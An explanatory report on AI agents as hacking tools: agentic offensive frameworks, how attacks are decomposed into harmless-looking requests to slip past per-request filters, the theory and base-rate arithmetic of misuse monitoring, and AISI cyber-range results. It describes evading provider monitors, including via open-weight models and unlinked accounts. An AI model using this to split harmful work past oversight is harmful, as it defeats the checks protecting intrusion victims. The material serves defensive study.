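# AI agents as hacking tools, and the detection of attacks split into harmless-looking steps

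## What an AI-run intrusion is and who can see it

A computer intrusion is a break-in to someone else's machines, accounts or data. Intruders usually work in stages. They look for a way in, gain initial access (a foothold), spread from there and take what they came for. For decades, skilled people did most of this by hand, using software tools that each handled one job. AI agents now do a growing part of it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans, acts, reads the result and chooses the next step. Agentic coding models, which companies sell for writing and running software, can operate security tools as readily as any other program.

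AI agents make attacks quicker, cheaper and harder to detect. In a decomposed attack, the attacker splits the work into tasks that each look harmless and achieve a harmful goal only in combination. Whether anyone notices depends largely on which records they hold and how much of the attack passes through their systems.

### The phases of an intrusion

Security staff describe intrusions using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a common language for defenders, based on attacks observed in the real world. A tactic is the purpose of an action, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way to achieve that purpose, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. The current version for business networks, dated 13 October in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques,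 including new entries on attackers' use of AI.

Five phases cover most of an intrusion. In reconnaissance, as MITRE defines it, the attacker gathers information for planning later operations. Entry, or "initial access", means getting into the network. Credential theft means stealing account names and passwords. In lateral movement, the attacker moves from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. Data theft includes both collecting the data and moving it out of the network, which MITRE's catalogue lists as separate tactics. Most of the other tactics support these five by letting the attacker keep access, gain higher permissions, or control compromised machines from outside. An attacker who wants to extort or sabotage the victim may then lock or destroy the data.

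Intruders don't always follow these phases in order. An intruder may get in with a stolen password, steal better ones inside, and repeat the middle phases many times before any data leaves. Throughout, the intruder has reason to try to look ordinary, as attackers did long before language models. MITRE calls this tactic stealth and defines it as concealing one's actions by "appearing as normal behavior".

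The same vocabulary applies when an AI agent carries out the intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers attack or penetration-testing software in which an AI agent plans and runs the steps. CISA found that these frameworks don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target, but they let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try a wider variety of routes.

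### What an agent adds to ordinary hacking tools

A conventional vulnerability scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches a known pattern. An agent can pick the parts of the site that seem promising, write and run its own test, and interpret the result. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) uses this contrast in *Cybersecurity AI* to distinguish automation, which repeats predefined steps, from autonomy, which requires adapting to situations the designers did not program for.

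Automated attacks are older than language models. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for systems that found and exploited software flaws on their own. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) see a qualitative shift from 2020 onward, as researchers scaled up language models and connected them to tools and outside sources of information, making them systems that could carry out long tasks. Earlier agents followed predefined rules and adapted poorly when conditions changed.

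In an AI-run intrusion, a model receives a goal and proposes an action. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the output, including any error message. The model uses that output to propose its next action. The agent can therefore correct a command or try another route after an unexpected error that would stop a fixed script.

Frameworks also divide the work among several agents. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework that appeared in July 2026. An operator supplies a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents perform them with security tools. The framework stores assets, findings and progress in a shared graph, so one worker can build on what another has found. The operator can also run many workers at once, limited mainly by computing cost.

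*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has compared AI agent frameworks with human attackers who lack them. The agency says the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. It also found that the tools these agents operate give a typical attacker no new capability, so the gain is in the labour they save.

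Agents that retry a failed step do not always recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation or failed to get past simple errors without a person's help. These failures matter most in long attacks, where a mistake in one phase spoils the phases that depend on it.

### Why a single request proves little

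In an authorised penetration test, an organisation pays a tester to break into its systems using an attacker's methods and report the weaknesses so that it can repair them. The tester scans, tries passwords and moves between machines much as a criminal would, so the commands alone don't show whether the owner gave permission.

ARTEX's developer made it for authorised testing, but Cisco Talos reports that attackers were using it in both criminal and targeted intrusions within weeks of its release. HexStrike AI, another framework that Cisco Talos examined, connects to ordinary programming assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so there is no separate class of "hacking AI" for a company to withhold.

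Mayoral-Vilches argues that AI testing can serve small organisations that could never afford a security team or outside consultants. A model that refused every security request would fail these users, while an attacker could switch to another model. The company running the model therefore has to judge the purpose of each request, even though an honest tester and an attacker would often word it the same way.

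### Three degrees of autonomy

Reports of "AI attacks" cover very different uses of AI. In the mildest, a person asks a model for advice and then carries out the attack themselves. Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes this as the main pattern in early 2025, when attackers used models to draft phishing messages in several languages, troubleshoot code and research vulnerabilities. State-sponsored groups mostly failed to get past the models' safeguards or to gain new offensive abilities.

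The change is larger when the AI carries out the attack under human direction. A person chooses the target and makes decisions at important points, while the agent runs the tools in between. The 2025 espionage campaign by an actor designated GTG-1002 worked this way. According to MITRE, a human approved the stolen data before it was exfiltrated. The attacker no longer needs the skill or time to perform each step, but still supplies judgement.

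In the most automated intrusions, a person sets the goal and starts the agent, and nobody intervenes until it finishes or fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. Within the year, Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported Google's finding that attackers had used a system dubbed exploit_agent to run such an attack. Adoption has been uneven. According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), in September the company still saw only the more advanced groups beginning to move from basic prompting to agentic work.

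The line between an AI agent that a person directs and one that runs unattended is open to dispute. Mayoral-Vilches argues that anyone who can veto a system's actions is a working part of that system, and gives the example of XBOW, an AI penetration tester whose makers advertised that it needed no human input. XBOW topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, but the company's security staff reviewed its reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches works on a competing system, so the criticism calls for some caution, but XBOW's makers acknowledged the review.

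"Fully automated" can also refer to different parts of an attack. Cisco Talos has observed "full automation of the attack chain", yet the same article treats autonomous lateral movement and data theft as likely future developments. An agent may work unattended only while entering a network, or all the way through to data theft, so anyone claiming full automation should specify which phases were automated.

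Numbered scales of autonomy do not settle the matter because they define their levels differently. Mayoral-Vilches uses six levels, from 0 to 5. Level 2 corresponds to the adviser, Levels 3 and 4 to execution with human oversight, and Level 5 to a system that handles every security task in all conditions without human involvement. Level 5 was still an aspiration in June 2025, and one unattended attack would not meet its definition. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) treats Level 3 as full autonomy. It placed 39 of 47 offensive systems there, while most of the 35 defensive systems stayed at Levels 0 to 2 because they needed human approval and had limited authority to act. Definitions of "agent" also differ. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, whereas most security writers apply it to any model that acts through tools in a loop.

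### Two places to notice an attack

In provider-side monitoring, the company that runs the model can watch for misuse in the requests and tool calls that reach it. The provider has the customer's instructions, the model's replies, the commands the model asks to run and the output that comes back. If the customer has stated a goal, the provider has evidence of intent that the victim may never obtain. But it cannot easily tell who owns the target or whether the owner agreed to a test. It also misses whatever the attacker does by hand or with another company's model. When the AI only gives advice, that includes the whole execution of the attack.

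In network-side detection, the organisation under attack works from telemetry, the logs and event records of its own machines, accounts and network. Its staff can see which account logged in, what that account opened and where data went, and they can find out whether anyone had ordered a penetration test. They cannot see the instructions that led to these events. Planning and reconnaissance from public sources leave no trace on their systems, and activity on a machine without logging goes unrecorded.

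In an invented example, an attacker targets an accountancy firm with eighty staff and one office network. The attack begins with reconnaissance, a survey of the systems the firm exposes to the internet. To the AI provider, this looks like the inventory an IT contractor draws up for a new client. The firm doesn't notice it among the automated scans that reach public addresses all day. The attacker then gets in through a bookkeeper's real account. The provider sees a request that could come from someone checking remote access, and the firm sees what looks like the bookkeeper working from home.

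Credential theft comes next. To the provider, a search for exposed passwords could be part of a normal security audit, and the firm's logs show an employee's account opening files it has permission to open. Lateral movement looks like IT support connecting to a colleague's computer. When the client archive leaves the network, the transfer could be a backup or a move to a new storage service. It is reasonable to accept each of these explanations, because on most days they would be right.

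Bookkeepers work from home and firms make backups, but few ordinary jobs involve logging in as a bookkeeper in the evening, using other people's passwords and then copying the whole client archive. The firm could notice this combination if someone examined the records together. The provider could notice it only if enough of the tasks passed through its service and it could connect them. A penetration test would explain the whole sequence, and the firm can check for one more easily than the provider can, because its manager can ask whether anyone ordered it.

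*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, an analysis on security engineer Vehent's own blog (2026), examines breaches at South Korean financial institutions. No single request looked abnormal. The intrusion became visible only when several weak signs occurred together, such as one session accessing an unusual number of records while similar queries arrived from many places.

Even if each action is ordinary, the pace and number of actions can be unusual, which is consistent with the NCSC's finding that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. CISA accordingly advises defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, along with disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. According to Otto's report, Google likewise found that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed. Defenders may not keep this advantage, as the NCSC warns that future frameworks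 could put stealth first.

### When no provider is watching

A model provider can monitor for attacks only if the attacker uses its service. Attackers can avoid this by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Vehent points out that when attackers do this on their own machines, there is no account for a company to suspend, no pattern of use for it to flag and no team to receive a complaint. A decomposed attack can then be noticed only on the victim's network.

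An attacker who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company still sends requests through that company's servers, and the company could in principle examine them. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access to commercial models. When an attacker uses one, the original provider still receives the requests, but the account may belong to the reseller, which makes it harder to tell one customer's work from another's.

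Vehent also cites Google's research on a China-linked attacker that ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already compromised, so the victim supplied the computing power for the attack. No outside provider could monitor the model, but the victim could have records of what it did if someone was logging activity on those systems.

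## The theory of recognising an attack from its parts

The AI provider or the organisation under attack, whichever holds the records, has to judge whether a set of ordinary-looking actions adds up to an intrusion. Two bodies of theory bear on that judgement. Since 2023, language model researchers have studied what a filter can detect from requests and answers. Intrusion detection researchers have worked for much longer on the statistical problem that, when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is good.

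### What counts as a decomposed attack

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposed attack by a harmful goal h and a series of requests q₁, q₂, …, qₖ that meet two conditions:

- all the requests together achieve h;
- no single request qᵢ achieves h by itself.

The second condition concerns only the final goal, so a request can fall short of h and still do harm. In many of the test conversations that Pramod and colleagues built, the agent took a plainly harmful step several requests before it could achieve the goal, and a filter could catch the attack there. The theory mostly deals with the harder case, in which each request is one that an honest customer might send.

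The requests may go to more than one agent. When a planner agent hands tasks to several workers, each worker's record may contain too little to achieve h, but the planner's record contains every task it sent out. Pramod and colleagues therefore consider the planner's record the natural place to watch. A provider can watch it only if the planner runs on its service.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses the smallest possible example to prove that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. A system has two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and one forbidden capability, f. A single rule makes f reachable for anyone who has both u₁ and u₂. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. The proof depends on the rule requiring both capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, anything two agents could reach together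 would be within reach of at least one of them alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough.

Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on the methods, acknowledges that logicians and security engineers already knew of this effect. The results on computing time are more useful. If a defender has written down all the rules, a program can quickly check whether a given set of capabilities leads to a forbidden one. It is much harder to list in advance all the minimal unsafe sets, meaning those that become safe if any one capability is removed, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

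The weak point in applying the theory to intrusions is the list of rules, because nobody has a complete list of the ways ordinary computer operations can combine into a break-in. The designer of a travel-booking system, by contrast, can state what each tool needs. A monitor also cannot treat combination itself as suspicious, because ordinary tasks often combine results. Spera examined 900 task records from two public collections of ordinary tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once.

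### Why judging each request alone fails

A filter that checks each request on its own treats identical text the same way, whoever sends it. Suppose an attack needs seven requests, and honest customers also send each of them. If the filter allows all seven, the attack goes through. If it blocks one, the attack fails, but every honest customer who sends that request is also refused. A better classifier would face the same choice, because the text of the request doesn't show which sender is the attacker. The information that distinguishes them is in the sender's other requests, in who owns the target and in what the sender does with the answers.

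Pramod and colleagues express the same idea in probabilities. The probability of the harmful goal is close to zero given the current message alone, but approaches one given that message and everything before it.

Such filters still have some use, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. A provider needs to block only the step that honest customers request least, and if they hardly ever request it, the refusal affects few of them. Blocking an attack this way is hardest when every necessary step is common in honest work, as at the accountancy firm, where the intruder's steps resembled inventories, remote logins and backups. *TwinGate* (2026) reports that in earlier benchmarking, filters without memory missed intent spread across several exchanges and also flagged complicated legitimate work.

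*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that testing models separately has the same defect, because an adversary can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone.

### Proofs about filters, and what they assume

Some theorists have gone further and argued that reliable filtering is impossible. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give three arguments for this in *LLM Censorship*, some of which matter much more in practice than others.

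The first uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Malicious behaviour is a property that some programs have and others lack, so no filter can correctly sort every program that a model might write. The same limit applies to antivirus software, which is still worth running. The theorem assumes idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly cover real computers.

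Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. If the reader knows how to decode a message, the coded version carries the same harmful content as the plain one. A filter that checks only the answer has no information about which codes the reader knows, and for any harmless text there is some code under which it stands for a harmful one. The filter must therefore block everything or nothing. The conclusion is this extreme because the argument requires the filter to block any text that could conceivably be harmful to someone, a standard no provider applies. The proof also assumes that the model can apply any code accurately, and it does not cover a monitor that reads the customer's requests along with the answers.

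The third argument applies most directly to decomposed attacks. A useful model must supply harmless pieces, and someone who knows how they fit together can assemble them into something the provider would have refused. Glukhov and colleagues note that the user must already know which pieces to request and how to combine them, which was a real restriction in 2023. Since then, agentic offensive frameworks have appeared that use a planner to break the objective into tasks, so the software can now supply part of that knowledge.

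Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit, that for some models no efficient filter on incoming requests exists. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles from cryptography, which are messages that are quick to create but take a long computation to open. They construct a model that opens the puzzle and acts on the request inside. A filter that has to decide much faster than the model runs cannot tell a puzzle containing a harmful request from an innocent message.

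The result assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. This is realistic if the filter has to check all traffic with little compute, but a provider can run a slower, more capable monitor on the small share that a fast filter flags. The result also requires the puzzles to be secure, which cryptographers assume but have not proved. Finally, it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings, whereas a provider has full access to its own model. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that was a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

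The proof shows that filters can fail because they have too little computing time. In a decomposed attack, the requests contain nothing hidden, but the monitor lacks information that more computing time cannot supply. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a provider cannot tell which accounts belong together, the same visible record could come from one attacker or from several unrelated honest customers.

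### How much a series of safe answers gives away

A filter sorts answers into allowed and forbidden, but a person can also learn a little from each of many allowed answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how much more confident a questioner becomes in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If p is the confidence before the exchange and p′ the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

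p′ × log(p′ / p).

The p′ at the front gives more weight to questioners who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold.

They then prove a limit on total leakage. If a defence keeps the expected leakage of each answer at or below ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term that measures how much the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if the answers are independent given what the questioner already believes.

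Such a guarantee can make a model much less useful. Suppose a provider wants a hundred answers together to leak no more than the single worst answer could. Even if the extra term is zero, it must limit each answer's leakage to a hundredth of that amount. The simplest defence that Glukhov and colleagues describe replaces answers with empty replies at random, and here it would give the real answer only one time in a hundred. Honest customers whose questions fall under the defence would lose 99% of the benefit. A more general theorem in the same paper shows that other defences also face a trade-off between safety and usefulness, which is worst when honest and harmful questions draw on the same knowledge.

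The limit holds for the worst case, so actual leakage may be far lower. The defence also keeps no record of earlier questions, so it must treat every question as one of a hundred. A provider that kept records could answer freely at first and become stricter as related questions accumulated. The measure concerns knowledge, so it is better suited to a model that gives advice than to an agent that acts, because an intruder needs working access to the victim's systems as well as facts.

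Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to data privacy. Organisations once removed names from datasets and considered the people in them anonymous, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining details. Privacy researchers responded by limiting what a series of releases could reveal about one person. An AI provider could similarly judge a customer's requests as a series, which requires a monitor that retains information about earlier requests.

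### Rare attacks and false alarms

A monitor that can see the whole series still has to pick out a few attacks from an enormous amount of honest work. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) introduces the problem with a medical test. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

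Axelsson then applies this to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate (the share of sessions or events that are malicious) of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share of correct alarms falls to 58%, but false alarms matter far more. With a hundred false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are right, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would bother to respond.

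The numbers are harsher for a large AI provider. Take an invented one with 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- true alarms: 90% of 100, which is 90;
- false alarms: 0.1% of 9,999,900, which is about 10,000;
- share of alarms that are right: 90 out of about 10,090, or 0.9%.

If checking an alarm took five minutes, the provider would need more than a hundred people working full days to check them all. Catching all 100 malicious sessions would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, there could be only 90 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million.

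The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. With 10,000 malicious sessions a day instead of 100, almost half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Axelsson acknowledged that the figures for the small network were assumptions, and doubted that intrusions would ever grow as fast as log data.

The number of false alarms also depends on the number of logins. At a firm with 1,000 logins a day, a detector with the same false-positive rate would raise about one false alarm a day, which one person could check. But over a year there would be several hundred false alarms for perhaps a single intrusion, so staff may get used to ignoring them.

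Published tests tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. These detectors look for agents that have followed instructions planted by an outsider, rather than agents whose own user is the attacker, but the same arithmetic applies to both threats.

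One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained scored well on the usual measure, ranking a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time. But when they set the attack rate at 2%, only 7.6% of its alarms were right, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. Even a 2% attack rate is 2,000 times the rate at the invented provider.

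Pramod and colleagues prefer that the operator first decide what share of harmless sessions its reviewers can check, then set the detector to catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. The researchers allowed 10% in their tests, which is practical for comparing monitors in a laboratory but would mean a million false alarms a day at the invented provider.

### What pooled evidence adds

Combining weak signals can achieve what a single detector cannot. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds:

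odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is how many times as likely a signal is in an attack as in a harmless session. The table starts from the invented provider's base rate of 1 in 100,000 and adds signals that are each three times as likely in an attack.

| Signals present | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24% |
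| 8 | 6,561 | 6% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 37% |
| 11 | 177,147 | 64% |

The probability of an attack is still negligible after two signals but reaches about 37% after ten, which is high enough to justify a person's time. Almost all of the increase comes from the last few signals, so a monitor that stops after two or three, or can see only two or three of the ten, gains very little from combining them.

The 37% follows from the number of attacks and harmless sessions that show all ten signals. Suppose each signal appears in 90% of attacks and 30% of harmless sessions. A single signal would be useless as an alarm because it would flag about three million harmless sessions a day. All ten would appear together in only about 59 harmless sessions, and in about 35 of the 100 attacks, so attacks would make up about 35 of those 94 sessions, or 37%.

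The monitor would miss the other 65 attacks because they would show fewer than ten signals. If it also flagged sessions with nine signals, it would catch about 74 attacks, but false alarms would rise to roughly 1,400 and under 5% of alarms would be correct. Pooling reduces the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms but doesn't remove it.

### Why real signals overlap

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, both among attacks and among harmless sessions. In practice they often share a cause. A login from an unfamiliar address, a new device and activity at an odd hour may all mean that an employee is travelling with a new laptop. After the first sign, the other two add little evidence of an attack. If ten signals were really five, each counted twice, the monitor would report a 37% probability of an attack when the true probability was 0.24%.

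Overlap can also help the defender. When signals rarely occur together in harmless sessions, as with the remote login, borrowed passwords and bulk copying at the accountancy firm, the combination is stronger evidence of an attack than their separate frequencies suggest. The defender needs records of how often the signals occur together, and there will be few records of rare combinations.

### The costs of longer memory and wider linking

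A monitor that pools signals has to keep earlier actions and decide which belong together. Pramod and colleagues work out how much computation the first task takes. A monitor without memory reads each message once, while one that rereads the whole history at every new message does work that grows with the square of the history's length. For 100 messages of equal length, that means 5,050 message reads instead of 100. They add that the gap is smaller in practice because a monitor need not run a check at every message.

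A monitor with a selective memory can catch more attacks than one that reads everything, even when cost is not a constraint. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which such a monitor caught 19 of 26 attacks spread over several sessions, while one that read the full log caught 13.

Sun and colleagues point out two ways linking can go wrong. If the monitor splits one attack among several histories, each may look harmless. If it merges the work of unrelated customers, their honest requests can together look like an attack. This could easily happen when eighty people in an office share one account.

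Waiting for more signals delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for cases where responding to every alarm is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. A delay does little harm while an intruder is still looking around, but a victim cannot get back data that has already left its network. If the monitor stops a session too early, it may interrupt honest work because of a few weak signs.

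Longer memory also means keeping more of what customers write. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a form of surveillance over users. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts and responses, but approved customers can have their content left out. For those with zero data retention, the company discards prompts and responses after processing each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, while the safety systems then compatible with zero retention assessed each interaction separately.

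Two large providers have responded differently. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, looks for misuse across related interactions without showing the content to the company's staff. Anthropic instead stores prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, under a rule set out in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and in force since 9 June 2026. The rule covers what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models and later models with similar capabilities. If it detects attacks equally well, OpenAI's approach would be better for customers' privacy, but staff who cannot read a flagged exchange may find it harder to recognise a false alarm.

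Honest security testers are the group most exposed to false alarms, because they deliberately do what intruders do. If one session in a thousand is an authorised test and one in 100,000 is an attack, there are a hundred testers for each attacker. If testers also show every signal as often as attackers, the probability of an attack cannot rise above 1 in 101, or about 1%, however many of these signals the monitor combines. The 37% in the table applies only if there is no such group.

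Proof that the target's owner ordered the test can raise that ceiling, but more memory of the same kind cannot. If 99% of test sessions came with reliable proof, the number of unexplained tests would fall to about the number of attacks, and the ceiling would rise to around 50%. Someone would have to issue and check the proof, and a volunteer who examines open-source software may have no client to vouch for the work. Sun and colleagues note the same trade-off for stronger identity checks in general, which make linking more reliable but reduce customers' privacy and cause some customers to lose access.

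## Tests of attacking agents in simulated networks, and what an attack costs

The base rate of attacks depends partly on how many people can mount one and how much it costs them. Researchers estimate both by giving AI agents a network to break into, usually a simulated one, and recording how far they get, how long they take and how much computing they use. Results have improved so quickly during 2026 that the models tested in the spring are already well behind the best.

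### Why ranges replaced single puzzles

For years the standard test was the capture-the-flag challenge. An organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the contestant proves success by retrieving it. These challenges are cheap to run and easy to score, but the best models now solve most of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its challenges by how much human experience they require. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

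A puzzle also tests one skill in isolation, whereas an intrusion is a long chain of steps that depend on one another, so small differences in reliability add up. Puzzles would barely distinguish an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps from one that succeeds at 99%. But on a chain of 32 steps, the first agent would finish about 19% of the time and the second about 72%, assuming the chance of success at each step is independent of the others.

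Irregular is a company that tests the security abilities of AI models. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes models that wrote code or analysed a network well but failed when they had to put such tasks in order or repair errors they had caused.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a study led by Stanford University, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in two agent frameworks. The frameworks solved similar shares of a standard set of puzzles, 48.6% and 45.9%. But on a real university network, one placed seventh among the fifteen people and agents that found any weakness, and the other came last.

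Evaluators therefore turned to cyber ranges, where an agent must work through a whole simulated network, keep track of what it has found and recover when something fails. SpecterOps is a security firm that builds ranges for AISI. Its sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, argues that condensed puzzles favour a model's short-term memory, while large networks demand long-term reasoning, which models struggle with. The argument for larger tests is sound, but results from SpecterOps' own work with AISI now show that the claim about models struggling quickly became outdated.

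### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network of about twenty machines in four sections. The steps run from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI built in a route for it to find. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that providers charge for.

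In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

Within months, AISI got better results from a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). By the summer, four publicly released models with private parameters had solved the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

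Ten runs are too few to rank models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a model's true success rate is about 7% to 65% if it finishes 3 of 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% if it finishes 6 of 10. The two results for Mythos Preview could therefore differ by luck alone.

Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, make luck a less likely explanation. This range includes operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview could not finish it, but the newer checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

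AISI has also tried to measure progress on a continuous scale, using shorter, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. But AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to measure further progress. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

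These results depend on how much computing the evaluator allows. AISI capped the shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that larger budgets raise success rates. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. An attacker who spends more than the evaluator did could expect to get further.

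In other respects the range was easier to attack than a real network, because it had no defensive software or staff looking for intruders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access, but it could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

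### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated machine for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its computers. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and use an attack path in a network where nobody had intentionally planted one.

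AISI gave three OpenAI models a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research domain, and no further guidance. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs from the technical report.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median model cost |
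|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the quickest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That was the best of twelve runs, so the median is a better guide to what an attacker would pay.

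Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it. A fair comparison would use the time human experts take to break into the same network.

How the models worked may matter more than how fast they were. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour also contrasts with the NCSC's earlier assessment that agentic frameworks save labour without giving a typical attacker new capabilities, because that assessment concerned the tools agents operate, and on Zero Energy the models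 made some of their own.

AISI acknowledges that a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold. The Last Ones also starts from inside the network, so these results are much more informative about what an agent does after entry than about how it would get in. AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

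AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In public use, the models would refuse some requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests used requests for help that OpenAI forbids, so they don't show how Astra would respond to an attack split into harmless-looking steps.

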